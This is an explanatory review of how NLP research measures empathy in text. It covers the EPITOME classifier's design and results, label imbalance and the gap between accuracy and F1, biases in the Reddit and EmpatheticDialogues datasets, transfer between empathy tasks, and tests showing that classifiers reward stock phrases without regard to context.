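The product *RS*ᵀ contains one number for each pair of reply and post tokens, and the number is larger when their vectors are more alike. Dividing by √768 (about 28) keeps these numbers moderate, and the softmax function turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying these weights by *S* gives *A*, which has a row for each reply token containing a weighted average of the post's vectors. If the weights for "terrifying" are 0.7 on "anxiety" and 0.3 on "attack", its row of *A* is 0.7 times the vector for "anxiety" plus 0.3 times the vector for "attack". The model adds this row to the token's own vector, giving *H* = *R* + *A*.

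It makes two kinds of prediction from *H*. The row for a marker at the start of the reply, which stands for the reply as a whole, gives the level (0, 1 or 2). Each token's own row gives a yes or no on whether it belongs to the rationale. The training penalty combines the two:

*L* = *L*(level) + 0.5 × *L*(rationale)

Both parts are cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that gives the correct level a probability of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 gets 2.30. Sharma and colleagues trained a separate model of this design for each dimension. Learning the rationales raised accuracy on the levels by only about 0.5 to 1 point, so their main use is to show people which words a score rests on. Removing the seeker's post lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

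### Why accuracy and F1 differ

The table gives the results on the fifth of each dataset that Sharma and colleagues held out for testing, in per cent.

| Dimension | TalkLife accuracy | TalkLife F1 | Reddit accuracy | Reddit F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 79.9 | 74.3 | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| Interpretations | 87.5 | 67.5 | 84.0 | 62.6 |
| Explorations | 86.9 | 73.5 | 92.6 | 72.6 |

Accuracy is the share of replies that the model assigns to the right level. F1 is calculated separately for each level and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of replies assigned to that level that belong there. Recall is the share of replies belonging to that level that the model assigned to it. The table gives macro-F1, the plain average of the three F1 scores, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

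A model can have high accuracy without ever finding an exploration. An older network that Sharma and colleagues tested for comparison reached 85.6 per cent accuracy on Reddit explorations, but an F1 of only 30.7. A model that answers 0 every time would get the same scores, since about 86 per cent of the test replies contained no exploration. Its precision for level 0 would be 0.856 and its recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.922. The F1 for each of the other two levels would be 0, so the average would be 0.307, or 30.7 per cent.

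EPITOME's own classifier does far better, but its largest gap, on interpretations, probably has a similar cause. Weak interpretations make up less than 3 per cent of the TalkLife test replies. If the classifier's F1 were 0.9 for absent interpretations and 0.8 for strong ones, an F1 of about 0.32 for weak ones would produce the average in the table. On Reddit interpretations, a rival model, DialoGPT, had lower accuracy (81.9) but a higher F1 (69.0), so which model is better depends on how much the rare levels matter to the user.

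Sharma and colleagues also reviewed the classifier's mistakes. It sometimes missed a short "Sorry to hear that!" before a long list of instructions. It labeled offers such as "Do you want to talk?" as explorations, although they don't ask about the seeker's feelings. It once highlighted the word "what" in "Tell them what you need" as a rationale, probably because so many real explorations begin with "what".

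### What 235,000 TalkLife interactions showed

Sharma and colleagues then ran the classifier on 235,000 TalkLife interactions about mental health. Supporters expressed little empathy by its scores, with an average total of 1.09 out of 6. Replies from women to women scored 32 per cent higher than replies from men to men.

Seekers liked replies with strong empathy 45 per cent more often than replies with none. They were also 79 per cent more likely to follow a supporter within a day if the reply scored at least 1 than if it scored 0. Replies with strong explorations, however, got 44 per cent fewer likes than replies with none, and 47 per cent more responses. That makes sense, because people usually answer a question instead of liking it. Two replies with the same total can therefore get quite different reactions.

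A like comes from the seeker, so it is the study's closest measure of the recipient's own view, but it is weak evidence that the seeker felt understood. People click "like" out of politeness, and seekers who attract warm replies may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues report associations and did not test whether making a reply more empathic would get it more likes.

They also found that most supporters don't improve with practice. Over three years, the average level of emotional reactions fell by 36 per cent, while interpretations and explorations hardly changed. Only 10 per cent of supporters improved by a point or more, and 69 per cent stayed the same or got worse. The pattern held for moderators, for more and less active users, and for groups who had joined in different years. One possible explanation is that experienced supporters lose patience. Another is that they learn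 to give more practical advice, which doesn't raise the classifier's scores.

*Modeling Empathetic Alignment in Conversation* (Yang and Jurgens, 2024) found a similar decline with a different measure. Annotators marked how the seeker and the supporter each appraised the situation, using the six appraisals from Wondra and Ellsworth, and linked passages in the reply to the passages in the post that they responded to. Yang and Jurgens trained models on these labels and applied them to 8.9 million Reddit comments. Mental health professionals matched seekers' appraisals more than laypeople did, but both groups did so less as they gained experience. The model that links the passages is fairly weak (an F1 of 0.46), so the agreement between the two studies is suggestive at best.

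Feedback may work better than practice. Sharma and colleagues had three computer science students rewrite low-scoring replies using the classifier's scores and some template advice, and the average total score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. However, the advice included phrases to use, such as "This must be terrible", so it is unclear how much the students learned beyond the wording. Among other changes, one student turned "Try mindful meditation" into "Have you considered trying meditation?", which Sharma and colleagues count as an exploration even though it gives the same advice.

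### Why not ask the seeker?

In a footnote, Sharma and colleagues say that expressed empathy may differ from the empathy seekers perceive. They measure expressed empathy anyway because asking people in distress to rate replies is difficult and carries ethical risks. They also cite psychotherapy research, which finds that expressed empathy correlates strongly with good outcomes and often uses it as a substitute for perceived empathy.

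The first reason is a good one, since nobody wants to send a survey to someone who has just written about suicide. The second is weaker because its evidence comes from therapy, and the case for EPITOME rests on the claim that measures built for therapy don't transfer well to short written replies. Barrett-Lennard reported that judges and clients often disagree even in therapy. Even if expressed empathy predicts how well a course of therapy goes, it could be a poor guide to whether a single reply made its reader feel understood.

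### Counselling codes and lists of intents

Motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking, uses a stricter definition of empathy. Coders using the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) listen to about 20 minutes of a session and give the counsellor a single empathy rating from 1 to 5. This rating is separate from warmth and sympathy, and only counsellors who grasp what the client "means but has not yet said" receive a 5. Sending love would not raise the rating, but the line about the empty house is close to the kind of understanding it measures.

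Coders also count particular behaviours, such as reflections. A simple reflection gives back roughly what the client said, and a complex one adds meaning. If a client's mother demands independence but phones four times a day, "Things are very stressful with your mother" is a simple reflection, while "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" is a complex one. A counsellor's mention of having had the same problem gets no code, whereas in EPITOME it can score a 2. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) describes a dataset in which experts applied these codes to written replies too, coding Reddit support replies sentence by sentence.

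Counts of this kind can favour longer replies. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) had language models write alternative counsellor turns for 34 real sessions. About 96 per cent of the models' reflections were coded as complex, against 39 per cent of those by the psychiatrist who had led the sessions. The coding manual allows one reflection code per turn, and that code is "complex" if any reflection in the turn is complex. The psychiatrist's median turn was 7 words long, while the models' medians were between 27 and 46, so the models had far more chances to include a complex reflection.

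Taxonomies of intent classify what each sentence does but don't measure how strongly it does it. Welivita and Pu (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, derived 15 intents from 521 sentences in EmpatheticDialogues, a set of crowdsourced conversations about emotional situations. Questioning (24 per cent) and acknowledging (22 per cent) were the most common, while sympathising accounted for only 5 per cent. The list includes disapproving because it describes what listeners did when asked to be empathetic, whether or not it worked. Designers can use these labels to see that a chatbot asks too many questions, but not to rank two replies.

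The schemes disagree most about advice. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) presents a taxonomy of empathic "tactics", based on 290 human-written and 303 machine-written replies to Reddit posts. Advice and offers of practical help are both among these tactics, according to the definitions in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026). An example of advice is "Definitely talk to your boss about it." EPITOME would give that reply 0, and a motivational interviewing coder would probably mark it as persuasion, which counsellors in that style try to avoid. A model could therefore learn to give advice or to leave it out, depending on which scheme it was trained on, and be described as more empathic either way.

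## What do Reddit threads and crowd-sourced dialogues teach a model to count as empathy?

A model learns what empathy is mostly from labelled examples, so it matters whose messages researchers collect, who labels them and how often each label occurs. Many studies take their examples from two collections. One is EPITOME's set of 3,081 Reddit replies, in which supporters seldom ask about the seeker's feelings. The other is EmpatheticDialogues, a set of about 25,000 crowd-sourced conversations that has labels for the speaker's emotion but none for empathy in the listener's replies.

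### How often each label occurs

Sharma and colleagues ended up with very few examples of some of EPITOME's levels.

| Dimension | Platform | None (0) | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Reddit | 2,034 | 899 | 148 |
| Emotional reactions | TalkLife | 3,656 | 2,945 | 461 |
| Interpretations | Reddit | 1,645 | 115 | 1,321 |
| Interpretations | TalkLife | 5,533 | 178 | 1,351 |
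| Explorations | Reddit | 2,600 | 104 | 377 |
| Explorations | TalkLife | 5,137 | 767 | 1,158 |

A program that always answers "none" for explorations would be right on about 2,600 of the 3,081 Reddit replies, or 84 per cent, and on 73 per cent of the TalkLife replies. Two of the older networks that Sharma and colleagues tested seem to have learned to do just this on both platforms.

The cross-entropy penalty used in training makes this habit easy to pick up. A model that ignores the text and gives each of the three levels a probability of one third has an average penalty of 1.10. If it still ignores the text but matches its probabilities to the Reddit frequencies (0.84, 0.03 and 0.12), the penalty falls by more than half, to 0.51, although the model has learned nothing about questions.

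The frequencies also affect how a trained classifier handles an ambiguous reply. Suppose that some phrase is ten times as common in weak explorations as in replies with no exploration. Replies with none outnumber weak explorations by 25 to 1, so a reply containing the phrase is still two and a half times as likely to have no exploration as a weak one. For interpretations, the frequencies favor the higher level. Strong interpretations on Reddit are more than eleven times as common as weak ones, so when a reply shows some understanding but its wording leaves the level unclear, "strong" is more likely to be correct. This may partly explain why EPITOME's classifier misclassified stock phrases such as "You're not alone" as strong interpretations.

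Researchers can give mistakes on rare labels more weight during training, but this doesn't add examples. A fifth of the Reddit data contains only about 30 strong emotional reactions, 23 weak interpretations and 21 weak explorations, so a few replies can noticeably change the F1 for those levels.

Supporters on these forums probably do ask few questions, so these findings don't imply that the annotators did poor work. But a classifier that learns this pattern from the forums will also predict few questions elsewhere, which may contribute to a Reddit-trained model's errors on one-to-one support chats.

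### Empathic labels on harmful replies

Reddit users also swear, take sides and write about their own despair. In *The uncivil empathy*, Chen, Lau and Frermann (2023) ran EPITOME's Reddit replies through two automatic filters for toxic or harmful content, one from Google and one from OpenAI. The filters flagged 423 of the 2,381 replies in which EPITOME's annotators had found at least weak empathy on one dimension (17.8 per cent), and 109 of the other 700 (15.6 per cent). An empathy label therefore did not indicate that a reply was free of such content.

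The filters overstate the problem somewhat. They did not take the seeker's post into account, and they sometimes flagged well-meant replies for words such as "suicide" or "shit". When the researchers checked 100 of the filters' decisions by hand, they disagreed with 13, and 12 of those were false alarms. Swearing was the most common reason for a flag, and it can be a sign of closeness between people who share a forum.

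In a second, more worrying check, one of the researchers read 50 flagged replies with high empathy labels and judged 88 per cent of them empathic but only 26 per cent helpful, meaning that they might improve the seeker's situation or mood, or were at least meant to. Some replies took the seeker's side against someone else or recounted the supporter's own tragedy, and several contained suicidal thoughts. EPITOME's rules allow unhelpful replies to score highly because a supporter can earn a 2 for interpretations by describing a similar experience. "I feel hopeless every day too" could qualify, although it offers the seeker no help.

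Chen and colleagues picked these 50 replies because the replies looked suspicious, and only one person judged them, so the 26 per cent doesn't apply to the whole dataset. Their advice to filter the replies and have people check the result before training a text generator on them still seems sensible. A generator trained on a harmful reply learns to write more like it, while a classifier can learn from the same reply without causing harm.

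### Conversations that start from an emotion

Hannah Rashkin and colleagues made EmpatheticDialogues in 2019 by pairing crowdworkers. One worker, the speaker, received an emotion word and wrote about a situation in which they had felt that way. The speaker then told the story to the other worker, the listener, who saw neither the emotion word nor the description. The published data contain the emotion, the description and the conversation but, as *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* points out, no labels for empathy.

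Suppose a speaker is given the word "guilty" and describes moving her father into a care home. The listener might answer with the line about the empty house, or with "My gran's care home has a lovely garden." The conversation is labelled "guilty" either way, so a model trained to predict the label learns something about the speaker's feelings but nothing about whether the listener understood them.

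Most researchers use the conversations to train a model to write the listener's next turn. This treats every listener as a good example, but later labels by other researchers suggest that many were merely polite. In a larger set of intent labels based on Welivita and Pu's taxonomy, about a third of the sentences are questions and 15 per cent are neutral. Of the questions classified by purpose under a separate taxonomy, 60 per cent express interest, 23 per cent express concern and about 1 per cent moralise or pass judgement.

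A model that imitates these listeners will therefore ask many interested questions, while a model that imitates Reddit supporters will ask very few. The contrast is large, although one set of labels counts sentences and the other counts whole replies. Part of it must come from the setting. A listener paid to keep a conversation going has good reason to ask what happened next, whereas a Reddit user may never return to the thread.

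A listener's manner is also much easier for a model to learn from these conversations than the speaker's emotion. *Muddy Waters* reports that RoBERTa classified turns as the speaker's or the listener's with an F1 of 0.95, but classified the speaker's emotion with an F1 of only 0.39.

### How two stock replies can pass

*A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 21 chatbots built to be empathetic, 13 of which used EmpatheticDialogues. Developers typically showed crowdworkers one message and one reply, and asked how empathetic, fluent and relevant the reply was. They also asked them to choose between two systems' replies.

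Lee and colleagues describe a simple program that would do well on such ratings. It checks whether a message is positive or negative, then answers either "I'm happy to hear that" or "I'm sorry to hear that". If 100 judges each rate one of its replies, each sees a kind, grammatical sentence that fits the message, so the program could get a high average. A judge who read ten replies in a row would notice the repetition at once, and a user would notice it by the third turn.

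To look for this kind of problem, Lee and colleagues tested the nine systems that had been trained on EmpatheticDialogues and had public code, including the original model released with the dataset. They gave each system the start of a real conversation, collected its next reply, and then continued the conversation with the human listener's actual reply instead. This meant every system answered the same 5,255 prompts. The drawback is that no system had to continue a conversation that included its own earlier replies.

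They measured specificity by how rare a reply's words are. If *R* is the number of replies in a dataset and *c* is the number that contain the word *w*, then

IDF(*w*) = log(*R* / *c*)

NIDF(*w*) = (IDF(*w*) − min IDF) / (max IDF − min IDF)

The minimum and maximum are over all words in the vocabulary, so the most common word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1. A reply's score is the average of its words' scores. In a set of 5,000 replies, the most common word might occur in 2,500 and the rarest in one. If "sorry" occurs in 1,000 replies, its score is (1.61 − 0.69) / (8.52 − 0.69) = 0.12. If "wheelchair" occurs in five, its score is 0.79.

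All nine systems were less specific than the human listeners, and most were within 0.005 of the original model. But the measure is crude. The line about the empty house consists almost entirely of common words, so a reply with a less common but irrelevant word, such as "wheelchair", would probably score higher.

Lee and colleagues measured reflection with PAIR, a model that other researchers had trained to rank counsellors' replies from no reflection to complex reflection. Six systems scored below the original model, and only one scored above the human listeners. The listeners' scores were low, so a system that copied them perfectly would still reflect poorly. However, PAIR was trained on counselling exchanges, so it may misjudge casual conversation.

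Lee and colleagues also compared the emotional strength of each message with that of its reply. They scored each text by its strongest emotional word, using a word list that rates intensity from 0 to 1. They counted a smaller gap as better, citing research linking clients' sense of being understood to vivid language that matches their own. On this measure, two of the older systems often did better than the newer ones. A close match may not always be desirable, since someone in a panic might prefer a calmer reply.

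The clearest differences were in repetition. Lee and colleagues scored each recurring phrase by multiplying its length in words by its number of occurrences, replaced the top phrase with a placeholder, and repeated this until no phrase occurred twice. "I am so sorry" in three replies scores 4 × 3 = 12, so it is replaced before "I am", which scores 2 × 3 = 6. The resulting templates show how much of a system's output is stock phrases. Human listeners produced 5,201 different replies to the 5,255 prompts, and the original model produced 2,614. CEM, a 2021 system that adds common-sense reasoning, produced 795, so it used each reply between six and seven times on average.

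The dataset can't fully explain this repetition, because all nine systems learned from it and two of them gave different replies to about 90 per cent of the prompts. One of the two, MIME, still began all its replies with one of 17 words, while people used 407. The other systems probably repeat themselves because a model trained to predict the next turn does well by choosing a reply that would fit many conversations.

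These systems date from 2019 to 2022, and current chatbots write far more fluently and at greater length. But rating one reply at a time can't detect repetition across replies in any model, old or new. Lee and colleagues also did not check their own measures against human judgements, so a better score on them doesn't prove that a system is more empathic.

### Does learning one kind of empathy help with another?

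In their 2022 review, Lahnala and colleagues traced such problems to how empathy was defined. Papers that defined it vaguely tended to evaluate it vaguely too, and only 8 of the 48 rated several aspects covering both emotional and cognitive empathy. The review also cites a 2021 experiment in which EmpatheticDialogues and a similar collection were not enough to train a model to predict empathy in motivational interviewing.

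Lahnala and colleagues asked what researchers expect to carry over when they combine datasets that share little beyond the word "empathy". They suggested a method from psychology. An observer guesses what someone thought and felt, and researchers compare the guess with that person's own account. Lahnala and colleagues knew of no text study that had used it.

In *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) later tested whether training a model on one labelling task helps it with another. They took 18 tasks from nine datasets and used each to prepare a model for each of the other 17, making 306 pairings. The tasks included EPITOME's three dimensions, the speaker's emotion in EmpatheticDialogues, and writers' self-ratings of empathy after reading news stories. According to the preprint, *Muddy Waters*, the researchers left RoBERTa's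 own weights unchanged and trained small extra layers, called adapters, on the first task. They then added and trained a new adapter for the target task, and compared the result with a model trained only on the target task.

Preparation rarely produced significant gains and much more often produced significant losses, which suggests that the 18 tasks don't all measure much the same thing. For example, F1 on EPITOME's interpretations fell from 0.63 without preparation to 0.55 after the model had first learned to tell speakers from listeners. A few losses were so extreme that a failed training run seems the most likely explanation. F1 on the speaker's emotion fell from 0.39 to 0.04 after training on explorations, though it stayed at about 0.38 after training on almost any other task.

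To find out what made the difference, two of the researchers rated each task from 1 to 5 on how finely the dataset's creators had defined empathy, how directly the labels matched the definition, and how likely the situation was to bring out empathy. Self-rated empathy after news stories scored 5 for its definition and 4.5 for the match. EPITOME's dimensions scored 3 on both, because a single level from none to strong compresses a lot of detail. The speaker's emotion in EmpatheticDialogues scored 2 for its definition and 1 for the match.

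The researchers then trained a regression model to predict the gain or loss in each pairing from these ratings and other features, such as dataset size. They shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much the model's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell.

| Feature | Fall in R² when shuffled |
|---|---|
| How finely empathy was defined | 0.40 |
| How directly labels matched the definition | 0.29 |
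| Source of the data | 0.23 |
| Language setting (conversation, social media or essay) | 0.18 |
| How likely the situation was to bring out empathy | 0.11 |
| Number of examples | 0.03 |
| Similarity of the two datasets' texts | 0.00 |

The definition of empathy and its match with the labels thus predicted transfer best, while similarity between the texts did not predict it at all. Training first on tasks whose labels named specific parts of empathy also hurt performance least often. The researchers conclude that the field needs precise definitions with several dimensions. This is good advice, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the table suggests.

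The 306 pairings reuse the same 18 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 306 independent pairings would. A rating that differs from task to task can partly identify the task, so the regression model may be learning which datasets transfer well for some other reason. A single target, distress after news stories, may also account for much of the apparent advantage of specific labels, since its scores rose after 13 of the 17 preparatory tasks.

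The baseline correlation for the matching empathy ratings, 0.92, is also oddly high, since the best team in the 2021 competition reached 0.558 on essays of the same kind. Overlap between the training and test essays could explain it, although the preprint doesn't discuss any.

The study was also narrow in scope. Only two people, both study authors, rated the tasks. They agreed well on the definitions and the match (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 and 0.83) but much less on the situations (0.46). All the data were in English, and the only underlying model was RoBERTa-base, which is very small by current standards. A large language model trained on a great deal of text about empathy might transfer between these tasks more easily.

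### What each community expects

Labels for empathy usually describe the reply. In *Empathy Practices in Social Media Discourse*, Chen, Hogan and Hale (2026) also labelled the opening post, to capture how people ask for empathy. They developed their labels on posts and replies from six communities on Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and trained language models to apply them at scale. They argue that empathy's value depends on context and that researchers should stop treating it as uniformly good.

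*Digital empathy study wins recognition at CHI 2026*, an announcement by Meedan, where Hale directs research, notes that a new parent who asks a forum for a cheap car seat expects a different response from someone who shares a diagnosis with a cancer support group. EPITOME would give a perfect car-seat recommendation a 0 on every dimension, the same score as a reply that ignores the cancer diagnosis. A model trained on the replies alone can't distinguish replies for which a 0 is appropriate from hurtful replies that also score 0.

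Wang and Juan (2026), in *Expecting Empathy*, measured the difference between communities. They collected 28,239 posts from three advice forums on Reddit, each with its top-ranked reply, and sorted the posts by whether their wording only asked for a decision ("should I"), only expressed emotion ("I feel stuck"), or did both. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, scored the empathy of each reply from 0 to 3. The table gives the average scores.

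| Forum | Decision only | Emotion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/careerguidance | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| r/Entrepreneur | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| r/personalfinance | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Someone who posts about a stressful decision gets more than twice as much expressed empathy on the careers forum as on the personal finance forum. Even a plain question on the careers forum gets a more empathic reply than an emotional post on the finance forum. Replies on r/personalfinance show very little empathy even to people in distress, and a model trained on them could learn that this is normal. But the posts may also differ in ways that a sorting method based on phrases wouldn't detect. Losing a job, for example, could be more upsetting than most of what people write about on a finance forum.

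Wang and Juan also report that higher-voted replies to stressful decisions were less empathic. The average empathy score was 0.37 in the top quarter by votes and 0.50 in the bottom quarter. This is weak evidence that the forums disapprove of empathy, because the correlation was only −0.075 and became slightly positive after controlling for reply length, post type and forum. The study also kept only one reply per post, so a high vote count may just mean the post was popular. On this evidence, upvotes would be a poor substitute for empathy labels.

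### Telling text, annotators and definitions apart

Two empathy datasets usually differ in their text, their annotators and their definition of empathy. A few comparisons hold two of these roughly constant, so they can show the effect of the third.

One team labelled EPITOME's Reddit and TalkLife replies by the same rules, so differences between the platforms should come mostly from the text. Strong interpretations appear in 43 per cent of the Reddit replies but only 19 per cent of the TalkLife replies. At least a weak emotional reaction appears in 34 per cent of the Reddit replies and 48 per cent of the TalkLife replies. By these rules, Reddit supporters show more understanding and TalkLife supporters more warmth, so a model trained on one platform will learn proportions that don't fit the other.

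The choice of annotator affects the results even when the replies are the same. Kumar and colleagues' three communication experts agreed much less about interpretations than EPITOME's trained crowdworkers had. Wang and Juan scored all their replies with Claude and again with a list of phrases such as "that must be". The phrase list scored 93 to 96 per cent of replies as having no empathy, depending on the type of post, compared with 61 to 78 per cent for Claude. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.23, although both ranked the types of post in much the same order.

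Claude's labels weren't entirely consistent with each other either. For posts about stressful decisions, it gave 61 per cent of replies a 0, meaning no empathic content, but marked only 49 per cent as containing no form of empathy, so at least 12 per cent of replies must have received both a 0 and a named form of empathy. Personal views can also affect human raters. *Empathy Prediction from Diverse Perspectives* (Chen, Carter and colleagues, 2025) notes that a person's perspective on a topic can influence their empathy.

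The effect of the definition is the hardest of the three to isolate, but comparing EPITOME's dimensions comes close, because they share the same replies, annotators and three-level scale. Training RoBERTa to detect warmth in these replies evidently did not help it detect understanding. In the transfer experiment, training on emotional reactions first lowered the F1 for interpretations from 0.63 to 0.56, and training on explorations first did the same. Training on interpretations first left the F1 for emotional reactions unchanged at 0.82.

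In the regression, the definition ranked above the source of the data, but no feature recorded who did the labelling, so the results can't show which of the three matters most.

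## Do empathy classifiers take account of what a reply answers?

How empathic a reply is depends partly on the message it answers. "I'm so sorry" may comfort someone whose father has just gone into a care home, but would baffle someone who has just got engaged. EPITOME's classifier takes both texts as input, yet its accuracy hardly fell when Sharma and colleagues removed the seeker's post. It may be that the classifier makes little use of the post, or that the post is seldom needed, because people on support forums rarely answer good news with condolences. *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports two tests of this, and both suggest that the classifier relies heavily on stock wording.

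### Matching phrases without the post

For their first test, Lee and colleagues built a model that reads only the reply. They took the passages that EPITOME's annotators had highlighted as evidence of empathy in the training data, such as "Everything will be ok", and stored them as a separate list for each dimension. The model splits a new reply into sentences and compares each one with every stored phrase. Its score for dimension *c* is the closest match it finds:

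*M*(*c*) = max sim(*v*(*r*), *v*(*z*)), over all sentences *r* in the reply and all phrases *z* stored for *c*

Here *v* turns a sentence into a vector, using a language model trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Suppose the reply is "I'm so sorry to hear that. How did he settle in?" and the list for emotional reactions has only two phrases. With made-up similarities, the comparison might look like this:

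| Sentence in the reply | "I'm sorry." | "Everything will be ok." |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry to hear that." | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| "How did he settle in?" | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The score for emotional reactions is 0.90. The other two lists might give 0.35 for interpretations and 0.55 for explorations. A second, simple model learns from the training data how to turn these three numbers into a level of 0, 1 or 2 on each dimension. The reply would get the same levels whether the seeker had written about a care home, a wedding or a broken printer.

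The table compares this phrase matcher with EPITOME's classifier on the Reddit data, in per cent.

| Dimension | Accuracy, phrase matcher | Accuracy, EPITOME | F1, phrase matcher | F1, EPITOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 88.3 | 79.4 | 59.5 | 74.5 |
| Interpretations | 92.7 | 84.0 | 62.7 | 62.6 |
| Explorations | 95.3 | 92.6 | 61.5 | 72.6 |

The phrase matcher is more accurate than EPITOME's classifier on all three dimensions, but its F1 is much lower on emotional reactions and explorations, as we would expect if it almost never predicted the rarest level. For explorations, an F1 of 0.98 on "none", 0.87 on "strong" and 0 on "weak" would average 0.617, very close to the actual figure. So EPITOME's classifier has a real advantage, but it may come from recognising rare levels, which depend mostly on how explicit the wording is, rather than from using the post.

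The comparison is also slightly inexact, because the two models were probably tested on different random fifths of the data. The dataset has no official test set, and EPITOME's scores here match the ones Sharma and colleagues published. Different test data could explain a gap of a point or two, but is unlikely to explain a gap of nine.

Lee and colleagues also had the phrase matcher highlight the evidence for each label. With as few as three stored phrases for a dimension, it could equal or beat EPITOME's classifier on some dimensions. However, the researchers chose those phrases by how often they matched the test replies, so the result may not hold on other data, as they acknowledge. EPITOME's classifier was also a weak comparison. On the same measure, it scores 64.8 for emotional reactions, while a "majority" baseline, which appears to highlight nothing and so is right about every reply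 without empathy, scores 67.0.

### "I'm sorry" in a technical-support chat

In the second test, Lee and colleagues examined EPITOME's own classifier. They took 1,000 casual conversations from the PersonaChat dataset and 1,000 technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, inserted a stock phrase into a reply in each, and counted how often the classifier then detected empathy.

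| Dimension | Inserted phrase | Casual (of 1,000) | Technical (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "I know how you feel", "I'm sorry" or "I feel you" | 997 | 992 |
| Interpretations | "I feel the same way", "I know how you feel" or "I understand how you feel" | 695 | 444 |
| Interpretations | always "I feel the same way" | 990 | 989 |
| Explorations | "Why?", "What happened?" or "Why do you feel like that?" | 969 | 994 |

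The result for interpretations was weaker. If the researchers used the three phrases equally often, "I feel the same way" would account for about 330 of the positive labels in each set. The other two phrases would then have received positive labels about 55 per cent of the time in casual conversations (365 of 667) and 17 per cent in technical ones (114 of 667). Something in the surrounding text must have made a difference, but it could have been the rest of the reply rather than the message it answered.

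The scoring scheme may explain why those two phrases did worse. "I understand how you feel" counts only as a weak interpretation, which is a rare label. The classifier that Jisun (2026) retrained on the Reddit data in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* did not predict a weak interpretation for any of 617 test replies. "I feel the same way" is closer to sharing a similar experience, which can count as a strong interpretation.

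The insertion test has limits. The conversations are unnatural, human annotators didn't score them, and Lee and colleagues don't report how the classifier scored them before the insertion. A technician who writes "I'm sorry" may be expressing mild concern, and "What happened?" is a good question about a crashed computer, though it isn't about feelings. Even so, it is hard to believe that 99 per cent of these technical-support replies showed an understanding of someone's feelings once "I feel the same way" had been added. A few words are evidently enough to produce a positive label, almost regardless of the surrounding text. This is a serious weakness in a tool that, as Lee and colleagues note, other researchers have used to evaluate empathetic chatbots.

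### Swapping the post

The insertion test changes the reply, but keeping the reply the same and changing the post would test context more directly. Lee and colleagues suggest adding cases such as "I got promoted!" answered by "That's terrible, I'm sorry." The reply would be appropriate if the seeker had been fired, so a scorer has to read the post to notice the problem.

One such pair isn't quite enough, because a scorer could pass by giving extra points whenever the post is sad, without checking whether the reply fits. Adding a cheerful reply to the test rules this out.

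| Post | "That's terrible, I'm sorry." | "That's wonderful, you must be thrilled!" |
|---|---|---|
| "I got fired." | Should score high | Should score low |
| "I got promoted!" | Should score low | Should score high |

Write *s* for the score of a post and reply together, and calculate

*D* = *s*(fired, sorry) − *s*(promoted, sorry) + *s*(promoted, thrilled) − *s*(fired, thrilled)

For the phrase matcher, *D* is always 0 because the post doesn't affect either reply's score. A scorer that adds a fixed bonus for sad posts also gets 0, since the bonus is added once and subtracted once. *D* can be positive only if changing the post changes the two replies' scores by different amounts.

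A low *D* would not always mean the classifier is flawed. Under EPITOME's rules, "That's terrible, I'm sorry" could arguably earn points for emotional reactions even when the news is good, because it still expresses concern. The case for giving it points for interpretations is weaker, because it misreads how the seeker feels. A swap test therefore needs people to rate the mismatched pairs under the same rules, so that researchers can tell a flaw in the classifier from a flaw in the definition.

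It also needs harder cases than the promotion. Supporters seldom mistake good news for bad, but they often get the mood right and the reason for it wrong. For example, "You must miss him so much" suits a message about a father's death, but it is a kind reply that largely misses the point when the person has moved their father into a care home and seems to feel guilty about it.

### Raters who could not hear the client

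Psychologists had a similar argument about human raters half a century earlier. Truax and Carkhuff defined accurate empathy partly as sensitivity to the client's current feelings, so raters would seem to need to hear the client. In 1966, Truax had four raters score 50 excerpts from therapy sessions, both as recorded and with the client's words erased. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68, about as high as the scale's reliability allowed. Chinsky and Rappaport argued in 1970 and 1972 that the raters must have been responding to something other than empathy as the scale defined it, such as the therapist's style. Truax defended the scale in a reply, *The meaning and reliability of accurate empathy ratings* (1972).

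Truax's excerpts came from only five therapists, so raters may have recognised a voice they had already judged good or bad. Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian's *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy* repeated the experiment with 64 counsellors, most of them students, and Carkhuff's version of the scale. Four raters scored a few minutes of each counsellor's interview with the client audible, and later scored a version with the client erased. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61 when both versions came from the same half of the interview, and at 0.51 when they came from different halves, where raters could not simply remember their earlier score.

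These figures understate the similarity because the ratings were noisy. The four raters' averages had reliabilities of 0.65 with the client and 0.69 without. Dividing 0.61 by √(0.65 × 0.69) gives 0.91, an estimate of the correlation without rating noise. The same correction gives 0.76 for different halves. Both estimates are rough because each is based on only 32 counsellors and any two raters agreed poorly (average reliability about 0.3). Rennie and colleagues warn against extending the result to raters who agree more closely.

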